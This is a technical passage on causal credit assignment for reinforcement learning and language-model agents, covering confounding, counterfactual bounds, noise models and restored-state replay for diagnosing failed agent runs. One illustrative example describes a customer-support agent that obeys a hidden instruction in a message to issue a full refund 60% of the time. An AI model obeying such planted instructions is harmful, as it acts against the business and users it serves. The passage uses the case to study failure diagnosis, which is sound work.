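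The player avoids this mistake, as does an agent that learns from its own actions. Such an agent calculates the probability of each action from what it has observed, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The random draw is unrelated to anything hidden in the environment, and the agent has access to everything else that influenced the choice. Schulte and Poupart conclude that ordinary conditional averages are causal in this setting, even when the agent sees only part of the environment. The goalie's health, for instance, affects the result of a shot but not the player's decision, so it adds noise without confounding the comparison. Conditional averages are also causal when researchers evaluate the same policy that produced the data, or when nothing relevant is hidden. AlphaGo could learn from records of expert games because both players in Go see the whole board.

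There is no such assurance with offline data from another agent. In one of Schulte and Poupart's examples, a driver brakes on seeing the tail light of the car ahead. A program is trained on drone footage, which records the cars' positions but not their lights, so it cannot separate the effect of braking from the effect of the danger that prompted it. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) also associates spurious correlations mainly with offline learning and partly observed environments. In medicine, for example, a patient's socioeconomic status may influence both treatment and recovery without appearing in the records.

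The assurance also covers only the agent's own choices. In the note example, the memory system decides whether to show the note. Even if the working agent learned entirely from its own runs, it could still misjudge the note's effect unless its prompt included the information the memory system used to make that decision. An engineer who later reads a shortened log is in the same position as the hockey coach.

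Zhang's hidden coin, introduced earlier, is the extreme case. The table lists the logged rewards and, for each of the two possible worlds, the rewards the other action would have earned, which no log contains.

| Coin | Logged action | Logged reward | Other action's reward, world A | Other action's reward, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average effect of action 1 is +1/2 in world A, where it is better by 1 when the coin is 1, and −1/2 in world B, where it is worse by 1 when the coin is 0. A plain comparison of the logged rewards gives zero, which is wrong in both worlds. Recording the coin would not reveal the effect, because each coin value occurs with only one action, so someone would have to try the other action.

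### Hidden causes in learned models

A model trained on an agent's unconfounded data can still be confounded if it omits something the agent saw. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) studies planning models that save computation by predicting only part of what the agent will observe. In its example, an agent enters a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. An agent that committed to a hug before seeing the bear would average 0.25.

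Suppose a model learns to predict the reward from the actions alone, using data from an agent that hugs 90% of teddies and 10% of grizzlies. Nine out of ten hugs in the data involve a teddy, so the model predicts 0.85 for entering the forest and hugging. As the agent improves, the prediction approaches 1. If the agent could also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, a planner using this model would choose the forest, even though the best policy there averages only 0.5.

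Rezende and colleagues fix the model by adding a variable that carries all the influence of the agent's observations on its action. One choice is the action that the agent intended before random exploration occasionally replaced it. An agent that always intends to hug teddies and run from grizzlies intends to hug half of the time, and a hug then gives a reward of 1. In the other half, it hugs only through exploration, and the reward is −0.5. Weighting the two cases equally gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, the correct value. The intended action is the only non-random cause of the final action, so Schulte and Poupart's result applies. Exploration is essential because without it the data would contain no hugged grizzlies. In a simplified Pac-Man game, planning with the corrected model earned clearly more reward than with the original. In a 3D maze that placed food at random on one of two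 sides, the corrected model correctly predicted food about half of the time, while the original was too optimistic.

A related error occurs when a sequence model, such as a language model, generates the actions itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's choices and results, but not on the prize's location, learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is 1/2, because it treats its own choice as evidence about the prize's location. The paper's remedy is to treat the model's past actions as interventions, so that only the observations that follow them count as evidence. The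 problem disappears if the model is given the prize's location from the start.

Asking a model for a run with a desired outcome can cause the same error. In the running example, half of all jobs were on track and half had the note. Among successful jobs, 69% were on track but only 42% had the note. A model trained on logs of notes and outcomes to imitate successful runs would therefore show the helpful note less often if it couldn't see whether a job was stuck or on track. If it could, it would show the note on 89% of stuck jobs, up from 80% in the logs.

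### Removing bias and reducing variance

Bias is the gap between the true effect and the value an estimate approaches as data accumulate. Variance measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next. Better credit assignment can reduce either, but more data of the same kind reduces only variance.

Splitting jobs by situation can remove bias or reduce variance, depending on how the note was assigned. In the original log, the split removes bias and changes the answer from −18 to +15 points. If the memory system instead ignored the situation and assigned the note by a fair coin flip for every job, the plain comparison would give 65% − 50% = +15 points without any split. With 100 jobs in each group, its standard error would be about 7 points. Splitting by situation would reduce that to about 6, so the same precision would need roughly a third fewer jobs, but the expected answer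 would stay the same.

The successes of RUDDER and Synthetic Returns are mostly of this second sort. In Key-to-Door, the apples are worth the same on average with or without the key, so they add noise to the key's estimated value without biasing it. Raposo and colleagues' Synthetic Returns agent reached human performance on the Atari game *Skiing* with 25 times fewer steps than the best earlier agent. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reported that RUDDER achieved higher final scores than their baseline on 29 of 52 Atari games. The agents in these experiments learned from their own actions, so the results show that the methods can cope with delay and noise, but not that they would cope with confounding.

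When GRPO trains an agent on the agent's own output, its uniform credit is also mainly a source of variance. Given the same history, a filler word that doesn't affect the outcome is equally likely to appear in runs that succeed and runs that fail. Its positive and negative credits therefore average out over enough runs, apart from distortions from the formula's rescaling and clipping. This averaging can take a long time when each run has tens of thousands of tokens and each task has few runs.

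To decide whether changing an input is worth the expense, first find out how the input got its value in the recorded runs.

| How the input got its value | What the log can provide | What changing the input adds |
|---|---|---|
| By a random draw that depends only on the recorded history | An unbiased comparison between runs with the same history | Lower variance at most |
| By a rule whose causes are all in the log, with both values occurring in every situation | An unbiased estimate after splitting or weighting by those causes | Lower variance, and protection in case the log is incomplete |
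| By a rule that may depend on something unrecorded that also affects return | An estimate with unknown bias, possibly of the wrong sign | Removal of the bias |
| The same way every time, so that only one value occurs | No comparison | The missing comparison |

Where confounding is strong, a few randomized trials can give a more accurate estimate than a huge log. An estimate's mean squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. The plain comparison in the note example has a bias of 33 points, so its mean squared error is at least 0.33² ≈ 0.109 however long the log is. A randomized comparison with just five jobs in each group has an error of about 0.096, all of it variance. If the bias were only 3 points, the randomized comparison would need about 530 jobs in each group to match the accuracy of an unlimited log.

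## Choosing between an interventional and a counterfactual question

An experiment that shows the note on randomly chosen jobs estimates how the note changes the success rate for jobs of that kind. But an engineer looking at one failed job often wants to know whether that job would have succeeded with the note. Success rates cannot fully answer that question, however many jobs the experiment includes.

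### Four levels of question

Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three layers: associations (seeing), interventions (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if something had been different. Schulte and Poupart split these into two kinds. A what-if question takes into account the choice that someone actually made, while a hindsight question also takes into account the result of that choice.

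| Level | Question about the note | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How often do jobs that received the note succeed? | 50% |
| Intervention | How often would jobs succeed if every job received the note? | 65% |
| What-if | How often would the jobs that went without the note have succeeded with it? | 80% |
| Hindsight | A stuck job went without the note and failed. Would the note have saved it? | A chance between 25% and 50% |

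The what-if answer is higher than the interventional one because only 20% of the jobs that went without the note were stuck, so their chance of success with the note would have been 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80%. The memory system's decision is evidence about whether a job is stuck. Once we know that a job is stuck, its chance of success with the note is 40% whatever the system decided. Schulte and Poupart prove that what-if and interventional questions have the same answer whenever the known facts include every cause of the choice, apart from independent random noise, and none of its consequences.

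With a hidden cause, the interventional and counterfactual answers can differ. The hockey coach from the previous section, who cannot see the player's health, should expect an ordered shot from close range to score a quarter of the time. But suppose the player is close to the goal and does not shoot. This player always shoots from there when healthy, so the player must be injured. An injured player never scores, so the counterfactual probability that a shot would have scored is zero.

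### Why action values answer interventional questions

The action value Q(s, a) depends only on what came before the action and averages over everything that might come after it. It can be written as

Q(s, a) = expected reward + γ × expected value of the next state

An agent that learns from its own actions can treat conditional averages as causal, as the previous section explained. Schulte and Poupart extend this from single steps to the whole return. If the agent's data give the right interventional probabilities for the reward and the next state at every step, then the action values calculated from them are also interventional, and each is an estimate of E[G | h, do(A = a)].

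A hindsight question also uses what happened after the action. In another of their hockey examples, the player is healthy and close to the goal, and a shot has a 50% chance of scoring because the goalie is injured half the time. The player passes instead, the team keeps possession, and it scores a moment later. Since only an injured goalie lets in goals, the goal reveals that the goalie was injured and that an earlier shot would certainly have scored. The value of shooting was still 50% when the player had to decide, because the player could not know about the injury. This information helps with the next decision, since the goalie is still injured, but by then it is part of the history and the question is interventional again.

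The hockey question has a definite answer because the rules leave nothing to chance once we know everyone's health. For most tasks, nobody has such rules. The answer then depends on two outcomes of the same run, of which we only ever see one:

P(saved by the note | failed without it) = P(fails without it and succeeds with it) / P(fails without it)

For stuck jobs, the denominator is 80%. The numerator is a joint probability that can't be observed in any run, because each job either receives the note at that moment or does not. Learning online removes confounding, but one of the two outcomes is still missing for every job.

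### Abduction, action and prediction

The usual procedure for answering counterfactual questions goes back to Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl (1994). *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) brought it to reinforcement learning and illustrates it with Alice, who chose the better paid of two jobs. A month later, she has learned a lot about her company and heard about the other one from a friend. She can now work out what both companies must have been like when she chose, and imagine having joined the other one with those facts unchanged.

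Their method applies three steps to a structural causal model of the environment:

1. Abduction: infer from the observed run which noise values could have produced it, and how probable each one is.
2. Action: set the input to its new value, as with the do-operator.
3. Prediction: recompute the run from the new input and the inferred noise.

An interventional calculation omits the first step and draws the noise afresh.

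Suppose a stuck job's noise term U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The job succeeds without the note if U is at most 0.2, and with the note if U is at most 0.4. One such job ran without the note and failed, so abduction places U above 0.2. The action step adds the note. In the prediction step, the job succeeds if U is between 0.2 and 0.4, which is a quarter of the range from 0.2 to 1, so the note would have saved this job with a probability of 25%.

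Buesing and colleagues prove that, if the model is correct, averaging the counterfactual answers over all observed runs gives the interventional answer. Here, the 20% of jobs that succeeded without the note would also have succeeded with it, as would a quarter of the 80% that failed. The success rate with the note is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40.

With a perfect model, abduction makes no difference on average. Buesing and colleagues used it because real models are imperfect. They tested it on a version of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets, and hid each tile from the agent 90% of the time. A model that generated starting layouts from scratch often produced unsolvable ones, so its estimates of how well a policy would do were badly wrong. A model that inferred the layouts from complete recorded games gave accurate estimates for the same policies, and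 training on the inferred layouts produced a better policy. These conditions were favorable, because the researchers supplied the true rules of the game and gave the models access to the hidden layouts during training. They warn that poor inference about the noise could attribute bad luck to the agent's actions.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) applies the three steps to a language-model agent that configures a mobile network. The input is the user's instruction, and the question is what the agent would have reported if the user had asked for something different. The software records the language model's random draws, so only the mobile network's noise requires abduction. A neural network infers that noise with the help of a simulator.

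To check the predictions, Farzaneh and colleagues used a second, more detailed simulation as the "real" network and reran it under the new instruction with the same random seed. Over 100 test cases, the average error in predicted data throughput was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run of the "real" network under the new instruction. For delay, the errors were 0.35 and 0.52. So abduction from one run can be more informative about that run than a new experiment. However, abduction was easier here because both simulations used the same software and network layout.

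### Would the note have saved a failed run?

The answer of 25% relied on the assumption of monotone noise, meaning that every value of U that leads to success without the note also leads to success with it. Other equations fit the same success rates.

Suppose the job has two independent noise terms, one that matters only without the note and one that matters only with it. Then the failure gives no information about the second term, and the chance of success with the note is still 40%. Or suppose there is one noise term but the note reverses its effect, so that the job succeeds at values up to 0.2 without the note and at values above 0.6 with it. Because the job failed without the note, its value is above 0.2. Half of that range is above 0.6, so the chance of success with the note is 50%.

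| How a stuck job would turn out | Monotone noise | Independent noise | Reversed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with or without the note | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Succeeds only with the note | 20% | 32% | 40% |
| Succeeds only without the note | 0% | 12% | 20% |
| Fails with or without the note | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Chance that the note would have saved a failed job | 20/80 = 25% | 32/80 = 40% | 40/80 = 50% |

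In every column, 20% of stuck jobs succeed without the note and 40% succeed with it, so even a perfect experiment on an unlimited number of jobs could not tell the columns apart. It could only rule out answers below 25% or above 50%. The share of jobs that succeed only with the note must be at least 40% − 20% = 20%, and it cannot exceed the 40% that succeed with the note. Dividing these limits by the 80% of jobs that fail without the note gives 25% and 50%.

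The third row helps in judging which assumption is plausible. Independent noise implies that the note would have saved 40% of the failures but ruined 60% of the jobs that succeeded without it, which is hard to believe of a short reminder. Monotone noise may understate the harm, since Wu and colleagues warn that unnecessary reminders can be harmful.

More detail about the run can narrow the range without any assumption about noise. Suppose half of all stuck jobs are repeating an old mistake, and the note raises their success rate from 20% to 60%. The other half are stuck for another reason and succeed 20% of the time with or without the note. The same calculation gives 50% to 75% for a failed job of the first kind and 0% to 25% for one of the second. An engineer who finds the old mistake in the transcript learns more from it than from choosing any noise model.

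### Gumbel-max models, bounds and independent noise

Monotone noise is easy to define for success and failure, but not for an outcome with many possible values, such as the next state. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four outcomes. Under the action taken, their probabilities are 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and the second outcome occurs. Under another action, the probabilities would have been 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. An outcome can be drawn by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into four segments of these lengths and picking a random point. If the segments are in numerical order, the point that gave the second outcome would have given the third under the other action. If the last two segments are swapped, it would have given the fourth. Both orderings produce the right probabilities for each action, but they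 give different counterfactual answers, each with certainty.

The third outcome is a strange answer because the other action makes it less likely and leaves the second outcome as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition that they call counterfactual stability. The outcome can change from i to j only if the new action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. Their Gumbel-max model meets this condition. For each possible outcome j, it draws a random number gⱼ from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and selects

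outcome = the j with the largest log pⱼ + gⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of outcome j. To answer a hindsight question, one infers values of g that fit the observed outcome, keeps them, and replaces the probabilities with those under the other action. Oberst and Sontag prove that when the input and the outcome each have two possible values, counterfactual stability implies monotone noise. The Gumbel-max answer for the failed job is therefore 25%. But they also point out that no data could distinguish this model from another with the same probabilities.

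Farzaneh and colleagues use the Gumbel-max method for the language model's words. If the software picks words this way, the assumption correctly describes its code. A different sampling method with the same word probabilities could produce a different counterfactual report.

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) calculates the lowest and highest answers that any compatible model allows, instead of choosing one model. It treats each noise value as a complete list of what would happen after every action in every state. The note example has four such lists, one for each of the first four rows of the table above. A task with 10 states and 2 actions has 10²⁰ such lists, far too many to search, so the paper derives formulas that give the bounds directly.

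Without further assumptions, the bounds are often too wide to be useful. In one of Lally and colleagues' small examples, a state leads to two possible next states with probabilities 40% and 60%. After an observation elsewhere in the task, the counterfactual probability of each could be anything from 0% to 100%. The Gumbel-max model gives 35% and 65%. They consider this unreasonable because the model raises the probability of the second state, even though that state was also a possible result of the observed action and did not occur.

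They therefore add a second assumption to counterfactual stability, called counterfactual monotonicity. It requires that seeing an outcome not make it less likely in the counterfactual case, and that a possible outcome that did not occur not become more likely. In their example, the two assumptions give exactly 40% and 60%. For the failed job, counterfactual monotonicity alone lowers the top of the range from 50% to 40%, because success was possible without the note and did not occur. Requiring stability of successful runs as well as failed ones leaves 25% as the only possible value.

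These bounds treat the success rates as known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also allows for errors in estimating them. Suppose the data show only that the success rate is between 15% and 25% without the note and between 35% and 45% with it. With no assumption about noise, the range for the failed job widens from 25%–50% to 13%–60%. More data would narrow the range, but no further than 25%–50%.

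Li and colleagues, whose Shapley credits appeared earlier, take the opposite approach and fix the answer in advance by assuming that the noise after one combination of state and action is independent of the noise after any other. When a counterfactual run reaches the same state and takes the same action as the observed run, it reuses the observed result. Otherwise, it draws a new one. They argue that this doesn't restrict the task, because any set of transition probabilities has a representation with independent noise, and the assumption "selects this representation". But that choice is a convention, and a different representation would give different answers about individual runs. For the failed job, theirs gives 40%, which is the interventional success rate with the note and doesn't depend on the observed failure.

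### The casino bandit

An experiment can answer some questions about unmade choices. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl describe a casino with two slot machines as an example of a bandit, a task with one repeated choice among options with unknown payouts. The machines sense whether a gambler is drunk, and they change their odds depending on that and on whether their lights are blinking. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and the lights blink half of the time, regardless of who is playing. The same two factors determine which machine a gambler feels like playing.

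| Gambler | Lights | Machine the gambler prefers | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Off | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who play the machine they prefer win 15% of the time. When an inspector assigns gamblers to the two machines at random, each machine pays out 30% of the time. An ordinary bandit algorithm that compares these averages can't distinguish between the machines, and it wins 30% of the time.

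A gambler can do better by using their preference as evidence. Someone who feels like playing machine 1 is either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking. Machine 1 then pays out 15% of the time on average, and machine 2 pays out 45%. For someone who prefers machine 2, the figures are reversed. So every gambler should play the machine they don't prefer. This wins 45% of the time, as often as a gambler could win by knowing the casino's whole payout table.

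The casino example involves a what-if question that takes into account the choice the gambler was about to make but not its result, so an experiment can answer it. The experimenter records which machine each gambler intends to play, assigns a machine at random, and keeps separate averages for each intention. Bareinboim and colleagues extend this to policies that take the agent's intended action as an input. Rezende and colleagues used the intended action similarly in their corrected planning model for the forest example.

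Schulte and Poupart doubt that this matters much for software agents. People may not know what drives their choices, but a program's interface defines its inputs, so a learner with access to the program can use them. A program that received the gambler's sobriety and the state of the lights as inputs would not need to record an intention. Their argument is less convincing when two programs share a job. A memory system may lack access to the working agent's internal state but still be able to read the agent's next planned action. If it compared jobs with and without the note separately for each planned action, it could find benefits that would not show up in an average over all stuck jobs.

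### Which question to ask

The question to ask when improving a policy is interventional, because a policy has to act before anyone knows the noise, and its next run will draw new noise. In all three columns of the noise table, the share of jobs that the note saves minus the share it spoils is 20 points: 20 − 0, 32 − 12 and 40 − 20. Showing the note on stuck jobs is therefore the right choice in all three. If the agent's intended action is on record and contains information that the rest of the history does not, it belongs in the history.

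Diagnosing one failure calls for a hindsight question, and the answer is usually a range. A range can be enough. The note would have saved the failed job with a probability of at most 50%, so its absence was not more likely than not to have been decisive. Anyone who gives a single number should name the noise assumption behind it, because it is easy to make one by accident. Suppose the engineer restores the failed job, adds the note and runs it 100 times with fresh random draws, and about 40 runs succeed. This is a sound estimate of the interventional success rate, but it estimates the chance that the note would have saved the original run only if the noise is independent.

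Even a doubtful counterfactual can help find a model's errors. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis under nearly optimal care, then trained a new treatment policy on the records after removing glucose levels and diabetes status. By standard estimates, the new policy was better than the original care, but it was actually much worse. The counterfactual estimates were just as optimistic overall, but they included a prediction for each patient. In 10% of the records, the patient had died and the model predicted that the new policy would probably have saved them. One of these cases revealed the error. The new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and the model, which had no glucose data, predicted a quick discharge.

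When a failure has many possible causes, Lally and colleagues search for the fewest changes to a run's actions that would have raised its expected return to a chosen level under every model compatible with the data. If changing one action is enough, that conclusion does not depend on which noise model is right, although it still depends on the assumptions used to tighten the bounds.

Counterfactual methods can answer an interventional question with fewer runs. Giving both branches the same noise reduces variance because the random variation they share cancels when their returns are compared. As long as each branch keeps its correct probabilities, the way they share noise affects only the precision of the estimated effect. A poor choice of noise model then increases the number of runs needed, whereas it gives the wrong answer in the diagnosis of a single failure.

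## Estimating the effect by restoring a run and changing one input

Restored-state replay estimates the note's effect by experiment. The experimenter restores a job to the moment before the memory system acted, runs it forward several times with the note and several times without it, and compares the success rates. Hidden causes of the original input don't bias the comparison, because the experimenter sets the input. Restoring the job is difficult because much of a language-model agent's state is outside its transcript.

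### The procedure

For one stuck job, the experiment goes as follows:

1. Save a checkpoint just before the input. It should contain the files, the running processes, the memory store and everything in the agent's context.
2. Restore the checkpoint into a separate copy for each continuation.
3. Verify the restoration. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, repeat every recorded action from the start of the run and go on only if every observation matches the record byte for byte.
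4. Set the input. Put the note in the prompt in half of the copies and leave it out of the others.
5. Let the agent continue under the declared policy to the declared horizon, and score every copy by the same rule.
6. Repeat with new random draws, since a single continuation shows only one success or failure.
7. Subtract the average return without the note from the average return with it.
8. Report a confidence interval with the difference.

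If 41 of 100 continuations succeed with the note and 19 of 100 succeed without it, the estimated effect is 22 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 10 to 34. This interval is for one job. To estimate the effect on stuck jobs in general, the experimenter would repeat the procedure on a random sample of them and treat each job, not each continuation, as one observation.

The branch that keeps the original input is the placebo replay. It is needed because a rerun often ends differently from the original run even when the input is the same. If the job originally ran without the note and failed, comparing the branch that adds the note with that recorded failure would attribute 41 points to the note, although 19 of them would have come from a second attempt alone. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, took 54 successful runs by teams of language-model agents and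 reran each one three times with the same settings. In 39 of the 54 cases, at least one rerun failed. Of 536 failed runs, 6.9% succeeded within three plain reruns.

Leaving an input out can mean more than one thing. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) simulates agents that each move and place fire suppression. It removes an agent's action in two ways, keeping the other agents' actions unchanged. In one, the agent makes the same move but places nothing, which isolates the effect of the suppression. In the other, the agent stays where it is and places nothing, which also removes the effect of the move.

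### Why the difference is unbiased

Zhang states that if both branches start from the same history, including hidden state, and follow the same continuation rules, the average difference in return is an unbiased estimate of the input's average effect across the histories the experimenter sampled.

Each continuation's return is a random draw from the returns that can follow its branch's value of the input, so the average return of each branch has the right expected value. The difference between the two averages does too, because the expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values, whether or not the branches share their random draws.

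Each premise rules out a different error:

| Premise | What it rules out | How it could fail for the note |
|---|---|---|
| The restored states come from the declared set of histories | Measuring the effect for one kind of job and claiming it for another | The engineer replays only jobs that failed |
| Both branches start from the same state | Differences that existed before the input | A file is missing from the copies without the note |
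| Both values are possible, and each means the same thing every time | Mixing several inputs under one name | A full prompt cuts the note short in some copies |
| Both branches share the policy, horizon, scoring and noise rules | Differences introduced after the input by the experiment itself | The provider updates the model between the two batches |

None of these premises concerns the reason for the original input, although that reason can make a comparison of logged runs misleading. In Zhang's hidden coin example, no one could determine even the sign of the effect from logs, but an experimenter who restored the logged states and tried both actions in each would find out which action is better on average. The experimenter doesn't need to see the coin, because restoring the state also restores the coin.

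Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, use this property with agents that answer questions by searching, reading passages and checking claims. They restore the saved state twice, run the chosen action in one copy and an alternative in the other, and let the same frozen policy finish both. Both copies start with the same hidden state, such as the tools' internal counters, but the agent still sees only its usual history.

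Meng and colleagues draw the alternative using only what came before the decision. If the choice also depended on the action being tested, a rule could, for example, always compare a bad search with an even worse one and give the bad search positive credit.

### What "the same state" requires

Zhang distinguishes three operations that researchers sometimes call replay. Re-feeding gives the model the earlier text again. Resuming the decoder continues from the model's stored internal state. Restoring the environment puts back the files, processes and other things the agent acts on.

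Re-feeding and resuming differ because a language model keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for every token it has read or written. When software re-feeds the text, the model computes these results again instead of reusing them. The new results can differ slightly because computers round, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which changes with how the software groups requests and splits up the text. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a slight difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

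Neither operation affects the environment. If a coding agent has deleted a file or installed a package, removing that command from its history does not undo the change. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, point out that files and process memory must be restored together. Restoring only one leaves running programs with data in memory that no longer matches the files. Several common coding-agent frameworks reset the files with the version-control tool Git but lose the state of running programs.

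Recent systems make full restoration fast enough for repeated experiments. DeltaBox saves only what changed since the last checkpoint and restores both files and processes in about 2 milliseconds on average. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies an entire running container, an isolated environment with its own processes, memory, files and internal network. The copies share memory until one changes it. For a chip-design program, this cut copying time from 86.5 seconds to about 1 second.

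Researchers without such a checkpoint can rebuild a run from its log. Luan and colleagues restart the agents and intercept each request to a model or tool. Their software returns the recorded answer if the request matches the log exactly, and stops at the first mismatch. Once the run reaches the chosen step, models and tools respond live again. The rebuilt part matched the log in every replay, but the same failure recurred in only 81% of replays. It recurred in 68% of reruns from the beginning. The gap between the two rates was about 10 percentage points when the software had rebuilt two or three steps and about 26 when it had rebuilt nine or more.

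A replay can match the original run perfectly up to the chosen step without being in the same state. Part of the remaining gap between the two runs is ordinary randomness, because the agents make new choices after that step. But in one case, Wikipedia's servers replied normally to the original run and returned an error for too many requests to the replay. The servers' state mattered to the outcome, and neither the log nor the restoration included it.

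### Measuring the noise floor

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how much re-feeding changes estimates of credit for single tokens in language models solving grade-school math problems. At points where the two most likely tokens were almost equally likely, Matteson had the model continue the solution several times from each token, then took the difference between the success rates. Matteson did this three times with the same random seeds. Two passes resumed from the decoder's stored state, and the third re-fed the text.

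Comparing the two identical passes gives the noise floor, the amount estimates differ when nothing has changed. In the main configuration, 15% of estimates changed between positive, zero and negative across the identical passes, and 34% changed with re-feeding. Across six configurations and three models, the floor ranged from 9% to 23%, and re-feeding added 14 to 28 percentage points. These figures exclude cases where every pass gave zero. A stricter count, limited to cases where the first pass was nonzero, lowers the added disagreement to 7–21 percentage points.

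Most changes were small. With four continuations per token, one changed answer moves an estimate by 0.25, enough to turn a zero into a positive or negative value. Estimates switched from positive to negative, or the reverse, in at most about 6% of cases. The average shift was −0.011, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so an average over many tokens should be largely unaffected.

Picking out individual tokens is less reliable. Matteson selected tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5 in either direction. In the main configuration, the sets chosen by the two identical passes shared 84% of their combined tokens. The overlap between resuming and re-feeding was 68%. If a study identifies "critical" tokens from a few re-fed continuations, rounding may therefore partly determine which tokens it selects.

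When Matteson switched to software that always adds numbers in the same order, all three passes gave identical results. Rounding therefore caused the effect, at least in the one configuration tested, and using this software fixes it, though it runs somewhat slower. The percentages apply to close decisions in short math problems and might be quite different for an agent that runs for hours.

You can check any input the same way, by running the placebo branch twice and subtracting one average from the other. With 100 continuations in each batch, chance alone would typically make two sets of stuck jobs without the note differ by about 6 points, so a measured effect of 6 points for some other input would be unremarkable.

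Repeating runs under different conditions can show where noise comes from. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) studied a robot-control policy in a simulator. Three runs from the same seed gave inconsistent outcomes for 39% to 60% of seeds. When the researchers also fixed the random draws behind the policy's actions, three repeats agreed for all 100 seeds tested, so the simulator was not the source. They kept the policy's randomness for their main results, because a robot in use would have it too, and subtracted the share of failures that became successes when simply rerun.

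More repetitions reduce random noise but do not correct a biased restoration. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) trained software agents on credit from replays and deliberately replaced some replayed tool outputs with others from earlier reruns. The trained agents got gradually worse as the share of replaced outputs rose, and averaging two replays instead of one recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. This artificial noise was roughly symmetric. If a replayed tool instead failed more often than the original, every replay would have the same error and averaging would not remove it.

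### Causal Agent Replay and the latest decisive step

Causal Agent Replay, Shah's software for diagnosing failed agent runs, offers five kinds of change at a chosen step:

| Intervention | What it changes | Example for the software agent |
|---|---|---|
| `do_resample` | Draws the action again from the same model | Let the agent choose its next command again |
| `do_action` | Forces a particular action | Make the agent run the tests |
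| `do_observation` | Replaces a tool's result | Show file names instead of an empty search result |
| `do_context` | Edits the history that the agent sees | Add the note |
| `do_policy` | Changes the model from this step on | Hand the job to a stronger model |

Shah's method redraws each step and compares the results with the recorded run. This can make harmless early steps look important, because the agent also makes the later, decisive choice again.

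One of Shah's examples is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. Suppose the agent obeys such messages 60% of the time and its decision determines the outcome. The recorded run ended badly, so its share of bad outcomes is 100%.

| Step | Bad outcomes after redrawing the step | Bad outcomes in placebo replays | Change from recorded run | Change from placebo |
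|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 60% | 60% | −40 points | 0 |
| Decide to refund | 60% | 100% | −40 points | −40 points |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Write a confirmation | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The lookup and the decision look equally important when compared with the recorded run. Shah's rule chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero, which is the decision. In a test on an artificial three-step process with a decisive middle step, the software identified that step and found no significant effect afterwards. Comparison with the placebo replays in the table also identifies the decision, without a special rule.

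The two methods can give different answers when the agent has a small chance to recover later. Suppose the agent reviews each refund before it goes out and catches 5% of the bad ones. With 20 reruns of the review, about one would end well, which is too few to show a clear effect, so Shah's rule selects the earlier decision. With 200 reruns, about ten would end well, and the rule selects the review. Compared with placebo replays, the decision has an effect of 38 points and the review an effect of 5, regardless of the number of reruns. Shah's rule finds the last chance to avoid the failure, which may not be the choice with the largest effect.

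Shah also reports how often a replayed model call produces the recorded action, because the outputs of models on shared servers can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness. A local model run alone with a fixed seed reproduced the actions exactly. The software also includes the different method needed to split responsibility between steps that cause a failure only in combination.

### ReplayRCA: testing a diagnosis by acting on it

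Canale and Soulis use replay to test how well language models diagnose other agents' failures. Their benchmark simulates the back office of an online shop, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and stock. A diagnosing model receives the full record of a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the shop to the state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. It also runs five placebo replays from the same step with the agent's original action. The score, which they call causal repair, is

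success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

Fixed rules check the final state of the shop, so no human or AI judge is involved.

The benchmark contains 62 failures, chosen from tasks where the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts and then succeeded in at most one of five placebo replays from its first irreversible action. The average success rate in those replays was 3.5%, but when Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% of continuations succeeded. Without placebo replays from the chosen step, a diagnoser that picked steps at random and changed nothing would therefore appear to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

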